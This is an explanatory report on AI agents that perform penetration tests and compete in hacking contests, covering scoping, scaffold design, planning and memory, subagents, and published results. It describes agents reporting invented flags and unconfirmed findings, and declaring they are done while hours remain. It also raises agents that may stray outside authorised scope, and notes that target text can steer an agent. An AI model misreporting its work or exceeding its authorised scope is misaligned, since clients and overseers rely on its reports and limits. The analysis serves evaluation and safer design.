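# Agentic AI systems in penetration testing and hacking competitions, and how far their results can be trusted

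## Penetration tests, hacking competitions and AI agents: the basics

A penetration test is an attack that a computer system's owner authorises to find weaknesses before a criminal does. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), adds a second purpose by defining the practice as a way of "gaining assurance" in a system's security by trying to breach it with an adversary's tools and techniques. Assurance here means confidence justified by evidence that others can check.

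Al-Sinani and Mitchell, in *The Rise and Rise of LLM-powered PenTesting Systems*, trace penetration testing to the 1960s, when governments and companies formed "tiger teams" to probe their own machines. It still depends on scarce experts, who may spend around 80 hours on one job. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have built systems around large language models (LLMs, programs that produce text in response to text) that do a growing share of this work, and have entered such systems in hacking competitions.

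### What a client buys

A tester first needs the client's written permission, because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries. The *scope* is the set of systems the owner has authorised the tester to touch and the actions it has authorised the tester to take. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) calls for the scope to be given as a list of network addresses, along with an "exclude list" of machines that the testers must leave alone, such as a payroll database too important to risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the guide, and recent surveys still list it among the field's standards. If part of the network sits on another company's equipment, that company usually has to consent in writing too, because an owner can only authorise testing of what it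 controls.

The *rules of engagement* are the written conditions of the test: scope, hours, forbidden actions, contacts and grounds for stopping. NIST (2008) describes them as guidelines and constraints that the parties settle before the test starts. The template from Scarfone and colleagues also covers how to resume after a halt, how to handle the data, and who signs, which includes at least the leader of the test team and the client's senior management. The rules also give permission. Company policy normally forbids anyone to attack company machines, and the rules of engagement lift that ban for named testers at agreed times.

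Someone must also be accountable for a penetration test. For tests of British public bodies and critical infrastructure, NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires one named team leader to be in charge of each test. The leader is responsible for the team's actions and advice, and both the client and the testers must be able to reach them throughout the test.

Scarfone and colleagues divide the work into four phases. The first, planning, involves no testing. In the second, discovery, the testers gather machine names, addresses, staff names and details of the software that answers at each address, a step other authors call reconnaissance. They then compare this inventory with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own experience. In the third phase, attack, they try to exploit the suspected vulnerabilities. A successful exploit often gives them only limited control, such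 as an ordinary user's account, but from that account they can see more of the network, so they return to discovery. Much of the skill lies in this loop between discovery and attack, which an AI system must reproduce to do more than scan. The fourth phase, reporting, runs alongside the others and usually ends in a written report.

Under the CHECK standard, the report must give the dates of the test, the machines in and out of scope, any sampling, and any restrictions the client imposed. The testers must confirm each vulnerability "whenever possible", judge its severity for this particular client, and offer a solution. They must also remove anything they left on the client's machines, as far as they can.

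Clients' engineers then use the report to repair the weaknesses, and their compliance staff give it to an auditor to show that testing took place. Compliance accounts for a large part of the market. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) names the payment-card industry's security standard and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) among the rules that drive demand. Beyond Cloud (2024), a British supplier, tells customers that they can submit its report towards a security accreditation. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) urges clients to treat a test as a way to improve their security, not as a "tick-box exercise".

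The NCSC has good reason to spell this out, because a client who only needs the document loses little from a shallow test until a real attack occurs. High sales of penetration tests are therefore weak evidence that the reports are good, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

### What each kind of test can prove

Some vendors sell vulnerability scans as "penetration tests". In a scan, a program identifies the software on each machine and looks it up in a database of known flaws. As Scarfone and colleagues explain, this checks only for the *possible* existence of a vulnerability. Scanners raise many false alarms, and an expert has to interpret the output. They also rate each flaw in isolation, so they may give low ratings to several flaws that an attacker could combine into something serious.

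A penetration test can prove more, because the testers exploit the flaw. A successful exploit shows that the weakness was there on that day, and a successful chain of exploits shows how far an intruder could have got from a given starting point. A failed attempt proves much less. NCSC guidance, as reproduced in Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, compares a penetration test to a financial audit: the organisation should be finding its own weaknesses from day to day, and the test checks whether that process works. On this view, a report that lists only weaknesses the organisation already knew about is good news, but only if the testers looked properly.

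A red-team exercise tests an organization's defenders as well as its computer systems. The testers pursue a goal, such as reaching the payment system, as a real intruder would, usually without warning the staff responsible for detecting intrusions. The exercise can prove that a route to the goal was open and show whether anyone noticed the testers. It is a poor way to list all of a system's weaknesses, because the testers need only one way in.

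A threat-led penetration test is a red-team exercise that imitates a particular adversary against live systems, often under a financial regulator's scheme. The European Union (2025) defines it as a framework that mimics the methods of real attackers perceived as a genuine threat. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how to run one, and A&O Shearman's law firm note *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explains that banks classed as "significant institutions" must undergo such a test at least every three years. The test gives evidence of how well a bank's live systems and staff withstood that kind of attacker. Errors in the intelligence about the attacker make this evidence less useful.

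In a capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking competition, the organisers build machines with deliberate weaknesses and hide a secret string, the flag, behind each one. A team submits the string, and the organisers' software compares it with the right answer. A correct flag is therefore strong proof that the team solved the puzzle, and checking it takes almost no effort. But the organisers have already done much of the work a penetration tester would have to do. They have guaranteed that there is something to find, said roughly where it is, and settled the question of permission. They also reject wrong answers, whereas a tester on a real company's network has no answer key to check findings against.

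### One turn of an agent's loop

An *agent* is a language model run in a loop in which the model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software around the model, including the prompts, the memory and the connections to tools. It may also include a planner, which decides what to attempt next and records what the system has tried. Some scaffolds also use subagents, separate model sessions that each take one bounded task and report to a supervising agent.

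In a harmless example, a team sets up a test server on its own isolated network and asks an agent to record which version of the server software is running. Many services send a short line of text, called a banner, when another machine connects, and the banner often includes the software's name and version.

The scaffold first assembles the model's input: the task, the address of the test server, a description of each available tool, and the notes, which are still empty. The model responds with a *tool call*, a structured text request that names a tool (here, a banner reader) and gives the server's address. Nothing has happened on the network yet, because the model can't connect to anything itself. A well-designed scaffold now checks the address against the scope. The scaffold then runs the banner reader, which connects to the server and returns a *result*, a line such as "ExampleServer 2.4".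 The scaffold adds the result to the model's input, which ends the turn. On the next turn, the model calls a second tool, which writes "version 2.4, according to the banner" into the notes.

The last four words of that note matter because, as Scarfone and colleagues point out, an administrator can alter a banner to conceal what the service really is. The banner is evidence of what the server sent, not necessarily of what it runs. If the note leaves out the qualification, the agent treats an unconfirmed claim as fact in every later turn, and the final report may warn the client about an outdated server that the client doesn't have. The example also shows how text from the target enters the model's input, so whoever controls the target may be able to influence what the agent does next.

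Because of this design, a result depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a claim that a model "can hack" is incomplete unless it names the scaffold. Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source testing frameworks on the same set of challenges with the same model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2. Cruiser scored 42 and LuaN1aoAgent scored 83.

### From typed suggestions to commercial services

People automated parts of penetration testing long before language models. In the 1990s, a tool called SATAN did basic network scanning. Later, researchers tried to automate the planning of whole attacks, using graphs of possible attack steps or Markov decision processes, which model a series of choices with uncertain outcomes. According to Al-Sinani and Mitchell, these planners typically needed extensive knowledge of the target beforehand, and their fixed plans worked badly when something unexpected happened. Language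 models offered a way around these problems because they can take in unfamiliar output from a tool and propose a next step.

The first LLM systems for penetration testing were assistants. With PentestGPT, a research tool from 2023 and 2024, the model suggested a step, and a human typed it in and passed the output back. Because no command ran until the human typed it, the human could also stop foolish or out-of-scope ones.

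Researchers then let the scaffold run the commands, and many of them divided the work among several agents with separate roles. Competitions such as Tencent's Security AI Hackathon and the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, led to further designs. Peng and colleagues also tested two general coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, with little more than a simple prompt and general tools. These scored 72 and 69, above most of the 13 purpose-built frameworks. The result comes from one set of challenges, but it suggests that a badly designed scaffold can waste its model's ability.

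Commercial services followed in 2025 and 2026. They are attractive because human tests are expensive and often rushed. Peng and colleagues cite prices of $2,500 to $50,000 for a single human test, and report that testers have to squeeze about 71% of projects into one week. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine describes a routine in which the user connects a model, sets a target, supplies the credentials and watches the system run. The author compared several such tools with human testers and judged them much faster and at least as accurate. The piece gives no figures for this, so it is best read as one practitioner's impression. The author also complains that the tools are very expensive to run and occasionally invent output, and expects compliance frameworks to take years to accept AI-written reports.

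### Three questions behind one claim

The statement "Our AI performs penetration tests" contains at least three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The system's ability to attack is the easiest to measure, because a successful attack leaves a trace, such as a flag or a working login, that someone else can inspect.

Skill at attacking doesn't guarantee that an agent's report is reliable. Of the 13 frameworks that Peng and colleagues tested, 8 reported an invented flag on at least one challenge. Some had mistaken encoded text, or a string in a similar format, for the real flag. Replacing the model with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate the problem. Competition organisers reject a false flag at once, but a false finding in a client's network goes unnoticed unless someone checks it. A system that wrongly concludes it has succeeded may also stop early and leave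 the rest of the network untested.

A report can therefore include weaknesses that don't exist or miss ones that do, and each error needs its own check. A *finding* is a weakness that a tester reports, and it is *confirmed* only when someone other than the system that reported it has established that it exists. To judge what the tester might have missed, the client needs to know the *coverage*, which is how much of the authorised scope the system tested and how deeply. The NCSC had already dealt with a similar problem with ordinary scanners. Its CHECK standard allows automated tools, but a company that relies heavily on them without enough interpretation of its own fails to meet the standard.

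Clients need to know whether a system can be run safely. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a penetration test may damage systems or put them out of action, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never fully remove it. With an agent, the client also has to ask whether it will keep to the scope and stop when it should. A high score for attacking doesn't show that it will, and if anything makes the question more pressing, since a more capable agent can do more harm if it strays. An accurate report is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent could describe every weakness correctly after reading payroll records outside the scope. The evidence has to come from a record of what the system did. Scarfone and colleagues already ask human testers for a step-by-step log, with the time, target, tool and command for each action, partly so that the client can tell its own testers from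 a real intruder.

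## How an agent plans and keeps track of an attack

An agent can check the version of one server in two turns, but an attack on a whole network takes far more. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent attacking a practice network of five computers made a median of 234 calls to its model and took about three hours. The planner's job is much harder in such an attack because at most points the agent could try several things next, and some of what it needs to know turned up an hour earlier.

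### Lists, trees and graphs

The simplest plan is a list of steps, such as scanning the network, looking up known flaws, trying to exploit them, and writing the report. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a to-do list of this kind. A list is easy for a model to follow, but it is poorly suited to tracking alternatives or to the constant returns from attack to discovery that penetration testing requires. AutoPT, a research system from 2024, allows some looping with a finite state machine, a fixed set of phases with rules about which phase can follow which.

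A tree makes it easier to keep track of alternatives. The target is the root, each service on it is a branch, and each possible attack on that service is a smaller branch. If one attack fails, the agent goes back to the last fork and tries another branch. PentestGPT, the early assistant, used a "task tree" of this kind, which its model kept as a text outline and rewrote as the test went on. A model can garble the outline when it rewrites it, so some later systems use ordinary code to maintain the tree.

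Trees work less well when a discovery on one branch matters on another. Suppose an agent finds a password on a web server, and the password opens a file server elsewhere on the network. Logging in to the file server requires both the password and a network route to that machine. Each step in a tree has only one parent, so the planner can place the login under only one of these prerequisites. In a graph, a step can have several prerequisites, and one discovery can open up several steps. VulnBot, a 2025 system, has its model convert the plan into a graph of tasks. Designers can also keep the tree and work around this limit. PentestGPT v2, built by Deng and colleagues, copies each new password to every branch where it might be useful and reconsiders branches it had given up on.

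### What the planner has to remember

The planner needs a record of the hosts (machines) the agent has found and what runs on them. The record must also include identities (user and service accounts) and their credentials, such as passwords and keys. It must cover the open sessions through which the agent already controls machines, the routes that determine what the agent can reach from where, and the attempts that failed, preferably with the reason.

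The links between these items matter as much as the items themselves, because a password is of little use unless the agent knows which account it belongs to and which machine accepts it.

Summaries often break such links. Many scaffolds condense the older part of a session because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. For example, an agent might read a settings file and find the password for the account "backup" on the file server. The summary correctly records "found the password for backup" but leaves out the machine. Forty turns later, the agent reaches a database server that has its own "backup" account and tries the password there. The login fails. The agent may then decide that the password is out of date and give up its only way into the file server. Or it may keep trying until the account locks and the client's nightly backups stop.

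If an agent's record omits a session, the agent breaks into the same machine again. If it omits a route, the agent may try to attack a machine it can't reach and take the lack of response to mean that the machine is switched off. If it omits failed attempts, the agent repeats them.

PentestGPT v2 therefore keeps hosts, services, credentials, sessions and vulnerabilities in a database outside the conversation, with the time of each discovery and a link to the step that produced it. But a stored fact helps only if it reaches the planner at the right moment. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer autonomous version of PentestGPT, with a different design from v2, that stores every observation permanently. At each decision, its supervising model session receives little more than the open tasks, the four most recently closed ones, six recent observations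 and any earlier results those tasks depend on. An early discovery can therefore stay in the database without ever reaching that session again.

Showing the model everything can also cause problems, because models can become less reliable at following instructions as their input fills up. Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50 short instructions from a penetration test, each preceded by varying amounts of realistic tool output. The models followed the instructions about 94% of the time when the text filled up to 40% of their maximum input, 78% when it filled 60%, and 61% when it filled 80%. These models are old now, and newer ones may do better.

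### Seven good stages can make a poor attack

Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that agents tend to manage single stages of an attack but lose track of information between them. Markovic (2026) summarises the review in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, on the trade site Help Net Security. The agents work from outdated information or link information to the wrong machine, account or session. They also take plausible-looking output as proof that an action worked, then pass the mistake on to other tools and agents. The reviewers attributed most failures of lateral movement (getting from one compromised machine to the next) to an outdated picture of the network.

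The review cites *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark that scores nine language models on separate stages of a penetration test as well as on the whole. Complete pipelines succeeded 31% of the time, and fully autonomous agents failed almost every time. This only partly supports the reviewers' point, because the models were generally weak at the single stages too, so the hand-overs between stages can't fully explain the low success rate. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so the 31% is a poor guide to how a current system would score.

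Agents complete whole attacks less often than individual stages partly because the risk of failure adds up across stages. The reviewers divide an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, asset discovery, vulnerability discovery, exploit intelligence (finding a suitable exploit), privilege escalation, lateral movement and persistence (keeping access). If an agent succeeds at each stage 85% of the time, and the stages are independent, its chance of completing all seven is 0.85⁷, or about 32%. To complete nine attacks in ten, it would need to succeed about 98.5% of the time at every stage.

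The stages of a real attack aren't independent, and the dependence can raise or lower the overall success rate. One reason is that targets differ in difficulty. If the agent's success rate at each stage is 100% on half of its targets and 70% on the other half, its average per stage is still 85%, but it completes about 54% of the attacks. An agent can also recover from an early failure by trying another route, and multiplying the stage success rates doesn't account for this.

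An error in one stage of an attack can cause a later stage to fail. If the agent records the wrong software version during reconnaissance, it may choose the wrong exploit, even if it then carries out that exploit perfectly. Tests of single stages can miss this problem when examiners give the agent correct notes at the start of each stage, because the agent never has to rely on its own mistaken notes. If an agent succeeds at each of seven stages 85% of the time, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 85%, depending on how the stages affect each other. Stage scores can show where an agent is weak, but measuring how often it completes an attack requires running the whole attack.

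The reviewers recommend that before an agent tries a password it has found, the record should show where the password came from, who owns it, which machine the agent may try it on, when it expires and which way of checking it the client has authorised. Such a record would have prevented the mistake with the backup account. They also warn against letting the same model both carry out an action and decide whether it worked. These ideas are sensible, but the reviewers have not tested their reference design as a working system.

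### Missing tools and bad plans

Researchers don't yet share a vocabulary for these failures. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the field's lack of a unified taxonomy. Deng and colleagues offer a simple taxonomy based on records of what agents did.

The researchers started with 28 systems, but only 10 met their criteria; the rest didn't exploit anything or had too little published detail. They then ran five of the 10 (PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise) on three benchmarks. XBOW has 104 web challenges, most of which take one to three steps. The PentestGPT benchmark has 13 complete machines. GOAD (Game of Active Directory) is a five-computer Windows network where a successful attack usually takes a chain of five to ten steps. Two researchers read 200 records of failed runs, 40 from each system, and sorted the failures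 into two types.

In Type A failures, 42% of the total, the agent has the right idea but lacks a tool, gets a command wrong or misreads the output. Engineering helps with these failures. When Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT the missing tool instructions, its score on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%.

The other 58% were Type B failures, in which the agent has the tools and the knowledge but fails to plan or keep track of the attack. Forgetting earlier discoveries made up 18% of all failures, and committing too early to one line of attack made up 16%. Endless scouting and failure to join completed steps into a chain made up 12% each. The mix depends heavily on the length of the attack. On XBOW's short web puzzles, 68% of the failures were Type A, while on GOAD, where attacks are longer, 79% were Type B. A vendor's results on short web puzzles therefore mostly show how well the tools work.

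Deng and colleagues trace all Type B failures to agents' inability to estimate a task's difficulty while working on it. Without an estimate of whether a path needs 3 more steps or 30, an agent can't determine when to give up on it. This explains premature commitment well, but it is less convincing for a lost password. There, they argue that an agent that doesn't monitor how full its input is can't predict that it will start losing information, which stretches the meaning of "difficulty" a long way.

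The claim that models can't judge difficulty may also be too strong. In a pilot study on 50 records, a model's estimates of the number of remaining steps were off by 4.2 on average, but it ranked the paths from short to long fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect). This suggests the model could judge relative difficulty to some extent, an ability the older scaffolds did not use.

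PentestGPT v2 does. For each branch of its tree it calculates a difficulty index:

difficulty = 0.3 × H + 0.3 × (1 − E) + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × (1 − S)

H is the estimated number of remaining steps, scaled from 0 to 1 relative to the other branches. E is the average strength of the evidence along the path, where a working login counts as 1.0, a confirmed flaw with a known exploit as 0.8, a software version that matches a known flaw as 0.5, and a guess as 0.3. C is the share of the model's maximum input already in use, and S is the success rate on the branch so far. The agent gathers more information if the branch scores above 0.6 and attacks if it scores below 0.3. In between, the model decides. If a branch still scores above 0.8 after three attempts, the planner drops it.

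For example, a branch with H = 0.5, E = 0.5, C = 0.2 and S = 0.5 has an index of 0.44, so the model chooses what to do next. After several failures, H might rise to 0.9 and C to 0.5, while S falls to 0.1. The index is then 0.70, so the agent stops attacking and goes back to gathering information. On one practice machine, the original PentestGPT obtained scrambled passwords and tried 47 times to crack them without success, but never looked for a flaw in how the site compared passwords. PentestGPT v2 gave up on cracking and found that flaw.

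On XBOW, PentestGPT v2 solved an average of 89% of the challenges with Claude Opus 4.5, while PentestAgent, the best earlier system, averaged 59%. The more prominent figure of 91% is PentestGPT v2's best result in three trials. PentestGPT v2 also took full control of 12 of the 13 machines, against 9 for the best earlier system, and captured 4 of the 5 GOAD hosts, against 2.

Deng and colleagues measured all of this themselves, and Deng was also the lead author of the original PentestGPT. The earlier systems kept their own tool connections, so the comparison mixes the effects of better tools and better planning. A second experiment separates these effects by adding one component at a time, using GPT-5.2 throughout.

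| Configuration | XBOW challenges solved | Machines fully controlled (of 13) | GOAD hosts captured (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty-based planning as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With the external memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tools gave the largest gain on the short challenges and none on GOAD, where planning and memory added one host each. These results match the theory's prediction, but a gain of one host on one practice network is weak evidence for it.

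A serious weakness of the index is that it does not distinguish unfamiliar problems from hopeless ones. On the one machine that PentestGPT v2 failed to capture, the way in was through a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent found the right service, failed three times and dropped the branch. In a penetration test, giving up this early would leave part of the scope barely examined.

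### A planner outside the model

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides a system into a planner, which chooses the next action; an executor, which carries it out; and a perceptor, which turns the output into a form the planner can use. In a general-purpose agent, a single model does most of this work.

They first tested such an agent, Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.5, on 120 targets from Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable software. They disguised the targets so that the agent wouldn't recognise them. Claude Code beat all four purpose-built systems in the comparison, but its planning was so erratic that a client could hardly predict what it would cover. It might scan every port (a numbered entry point for network connections) in one session and only the first thousand in the next, or download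 an exploit and abandon it for an unrelated idea.

Their own system, CheckMate, uses a classical planner instead of the model for long-range planning. Classical planners are much older than language models. The planner works with a list of facts and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, the facts that hold afterwards. For instance, the action "identify the software version" requires the fact "web server found" and produces the fact "version known", which makes other actions available.

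A traditional planner must be given the effects of every action in advance. That rules out most penetration testing, since nobody knows what a scan will find until it has run. CheckMate leaves the effects of such an action blank until the executor has run it, and then a model reads the output and fills them in. On each turn, the planner works out which actions are possible, a model picks one, the executor runs it, and the perceptor adds the new facts.

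This arrangement prevents several of the failures described above. The facts are stored outside the model's input, so they aren't lost when the conversation gets long. The planner won't propose a step whose prerequisites are missing, and it won't miss an action that has become possible. A person can also read the plan and see why each step is there.

But the planner works only from the facts it receives, so a wrong version number from the perceptor still leads to the wrong attack. It can also choose only from the actions its designers have defined. When CheckMate runs out of actions, its published algorithm reports the target as "unsolvable". That word would be misleading in a client's report, because the result shows only that none of CheckMate's ready-made actions led to the goal.

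Wang and colleagues say that CheckMate improved success rates by "over 20%" compared with Claude Code, but don't state whether they mean percentage points or a relative gain. CheckMate obtained an ordinary user's control of the target in 88% of its attempts. If the improvement refers to that rate, Claude Code's rate would be below 68% (percentage points) or below about 73% (relative gain). Either way, the improvement is substantial, though smaller than the gain from the older systems to Claude Code.

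The savings in money and time are clearer. On 20 tasks that both systems could complete, CheckMate averaged $0.68 and 7.75 minutes, less than half of Claude Code's cost and time. When Wang and colleagues repeated tasks three times, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code failed at least once on a quarter of the tasks. A buyer may care more about this consistency than about the success rate, because a test whose results change from one run to the next is hard to rely on. However, most Vulhub targets contain a single vulnerable application, so these results provide little evidence about attacks that cross a network, where planning should matter most.

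Incalmo, another research system, was built for that kind of attack. It places a layer of software between the model and the network. The model outputs a general task, such as scanning a network or taking over a host, and the layer translates it into detailed commands. The layer also keeps a record of the network and works out which paths are open. This lets the model choose where to go next without having to get the syntax right or keep track of which password belongs where. According to Markovic, Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory environments, while the strongest competing system did so in 3. But Incalmo failed on a live network, and its laboratory results are partly due to the people who wrote the layer, who supplied much of the skill that the other systems had to get from the model.

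### Whether stronger models remove the problem

Better models may make some of this machinery unnecessary. When Deng and colleagues ran the five older systems on XBOW, they scored between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The range was narrower with GPT-5, so the scaffolds mattered less. Several of their features, such as the modules that summarise output, had mainly made up for the limits of 2023-era models. The newer model helped much less on GOAD, where four of the systems went from no captured hosts to one, and Cochise, which specialises in that type of network, went from one to two.

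Lovelace and colleagues used later models to compare the original PentestGPT with its newer autonomous version. The original ran the openly available model Kimi K2.5, with a human typing in its commands, while the new version ran Claude Opus 4.8. Both solved the easiest of three practice machines every time. On the other two, the original stalled after 7 to 9 of 14 subtasks, while the new version completed all 14 in every run that counted. The two systems differed in model, scaffold and degree of autonomy, so we can't tell which of these made the difference. All three machines also have public solutions, which the models may have seen in training.

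They then gave both systems an additional memory of what the agent had already explored, which should have helped if forgetting was holding the agents back. It didn't improve the outcome in either system, and in the old one it nearly tripled the reasoning time per cycle. But the autonomous agent had never repeated a search even without the extra memory, so it had no forgetting to correct. This is compatible with the gain from memory that Deng and colleagues measured, because their basic agent started with no lasting record, whereas the autonomous PentestGPT already had a complete database.

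The old system's failures looked mostly like bad judgement. In one run, it found a file whose name was the password, but it tried the file's contents instead and then spent about ten cycles guessing passwords. In another run, the agent forgot that it had already analysed a network recording and analysed it again. It recovered from that, but eventually got stuck because it had misread a different clue.

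To see what happens in a longer attack, Lovelace and colleagues ran the autonomous system three times with the stronger Claude Opus 5 against Enigma, a harder machine on the training site Hack The Box. All three runs used up their 60 decisions without gaining access. In each run, the agent created between 56 and 59 tasks, nearly all of them for listing or testing parts of the target. The final records of two runs contain no attempt at exploitation, although in one of them the agent had selected such a task before a crash erased it. In the third run, the agent made four attempts, and all failed. The agent kept dividing the same two services into ever smaller questions, even though it still had its notes. The maintainers of PentestGPT had seen the same behavior in a run of their own.

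A stronger model and a complete record did not prevent a planning failure here. Three exploratory runs are too few to tell how common the problem is, and the scaffold may be part of the cause. It lets the supervising session propose only one new task per decision, which could well encourage small, safe steps. Lovelace and colleagues did not try Opus 5 on Enigma in any other scaffold.

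## How the work is divided among subagents

Many scaffolds divide an attack among a supervising agent and several subagents. It isn't obvious that this should work better than a single agent, since both approaches often use the same model.

### What splitting gains and costs

The main reason to divide work among subagents is to keep each session's input short enough for the model to stay reliable. The output of one network scan can take up much of that space. A subagent starts with an empty history, reads the scan and returns a paragraph, so the raw output never reaches the supervisor. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed VulnBot with this problem in mind. They attributed 42% of 203 failures by two Llama models on practice tasks to lost context, more than to any other cause. In the exploitation phase, the models often forgot machines they had already scanned.

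Splitting the work can also save time, because several subagents can examine different machines at once. Instructions can be shorter and more specific too, because a subagent that only looks at web servers needs advice about web servers and a handful of tools, whereas a single agent's prompt has to cover everything.

The drawback of dividing the work is that every handoff can lose detail. Suppose a subagent finds that a file server lets anyone log in without a password but shows them only an empty folder. If it reports "file server accepts anonymous logins", the supervisor may list a minor weakness as serious, or send a second subagent to look for files that aren't there. The supervisor would have trouble catching the mistake because the evidence stayed in the first subagent's session.

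Subagents can also interfere with each other. If two of them each keep to a limit of three password attempts on the same account, the account still receives six and may lock. They may scan the same machine twice. All of this uses tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge. Each new session also uses tokens to read its instructions and background, and the supervisor uses more to read the reports.

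VulnBot illustrates how much depends on the handoffs. Kong and colleagues began with the usual five phases of a penetration test, but information from the early phases kept getting lost before the later ones. They cut the phases to three (reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation) and added a summariser that reports each phase's results to the next, including any access gained to the target.

They then removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on 11 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, using Llama 3.1 405B. The full system completed 55 subtasks, compared with 32 without separate roles and 27 without the summariser. It finished 3 of the 11 tasks from start to finish, while the reduced versions finished none. In their main experiment, the same model without VulnBot completed 29 subtasks of this kind, so a divided system with no summariser did no better than an undivided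 one. The models are old and the numbers are small, but these results suggest that dividing the work helps little unless information is passed between the agents effectively.

### Fixed roles or subagents on demand

VulnBot's roles are fixed in advance, as are those of an open-source system described in Help Net Security's *PentAGI*. In that system, an orchestrator (a supervising agent) coordinates a researcher that looks up known vulnerabilities, a developer that plans the attack, and an executor that runs the commands in isolated containers.

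Fixed roles have practical advantages. Designers can test each prompt before using it on a client's system, and they can give each role only the tools it needs. When something goes wrong, an engineer reading the log knows which role should have done what. But some tasks in real tests fit no role or come up in an order the designers didn't plan for.

Rapid7's *Formalizing Red Teaming Offensive Methodology as a Multi-Agent AI Architecture* (2026) describes the security company's attempt to keep fixed roles without a fixed order. Rapid7 based the design on the to-do lists its testers kept during real jobs. An orchestrator assigns work based on the state of the job but does no testing itself. Specialist agents handle enumeration (listing what a system exposes), code review, dynamic testing (trying things against the running system) and reporting.

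When Rapid7 gave an agent a whole scope at once, the results were shallow and scattered. The company now splits the scope into chunks, such as one feature of an application, and each chunk goes through all the specialists separately. A chunk moves forward only when it meets set criteria, and it goes back if something new turns up, such as an address that enumeration missed but code review found. A human tester approves every dynamic test. Ordinary scripts handle mechanical lookups, which Rapid7 says reduced token use "dramatically" in phases that need many lookups.

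This is a sensible design, and the list of finished chunks gives the tester a rough record of what has been covered. But an agent that sees one feature at a time is likely to miss attacks that combine minor flaws in different features. Rapid7 mentions that experienced testers combine results across the parts of a target, but describes no agent that does so. The company also reports "exceptional results" from running the system with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, but it gives no figures and has a commercial interest because it sells a red-teaming service.

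The alternative is to create subagents on demand. The supervisor decides what it needs, and the scaffold writes a prompt for that job. This handles unexpected situations better, but nobody reads or tests the prompts before they are used.

### How ARTEMIS works

The best-documented system that creates subagents on demand is ARTEMIS, from researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and a trial against human professionals.

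ARTEMIS first turns the assignment into a long, nested to-do list, which the supervisor then works from. The supervisor can start, stop and question subagents, read their logs, keep notes, search the web and submit vulnerabilities. When it delegates a task, a separate module writes the subagent's prompt, which suggests suitable tools and describes how the subagent should behave, partly to keep it within scope. This happens outside the supervisor's session so that the prompts don't fill up its input. The subagents run on a modified version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. During the trial, an average of 2.82 subagents ran at once, and never more than 8.

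A triage module examines each vulnerability before ARTEMIS submits it. It first checks whether the description makes sense, falls within scope and isn't a duplicate. It then tries to reproduce the vulnerability and, if that works, assigns a severity and writes the report. If the vulnerability fails either of the first two steps, the module sends it back to the supervisor with an explanation.

A check by the triage module doesn't confirm a finding, because the module is part of the system that reported it and may make the same mistakes. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server had returned the standard web code for success. The server had rejected the password and sent the agent back to the login page, and the code showed only that this page had loaded. A triager that repeats the request gets the same response and can misread it in the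 same way.

The last component deals with agents that stop too soon. A model will often report that it has found enough, or that nothing is left to find, with hours still available. When the ARTEMIS supervisor does this, the scaffold summarises the session, clears the supervisor's input and starts a new session from the summary. It can also switch the supervisor to a different model, which may try different things.

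### The university trial

Lin and colleagues ran the trial on the live computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines on 12 subnetworks. Each tester received an account with a student's permissions. The ten human professionals received a flat $2,000 each and worked for about ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 counted.

ARTEMIS had two versions. The first used GPT-5 throughout. The second used Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents and rotated five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through the supervisor role. This mixed version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and 9 of its 11 submitted findings were valid. The GPT-5 version came seventh, with 6 valid findings out of 11.

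| Tester | Place (of 15) | Valid findings / submitted | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human P1 | 1 | 13 / 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 9 / 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Human P2 | 3 | 8 / 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Human P4 | 4 | 13 / 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 6 / 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 4 / 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
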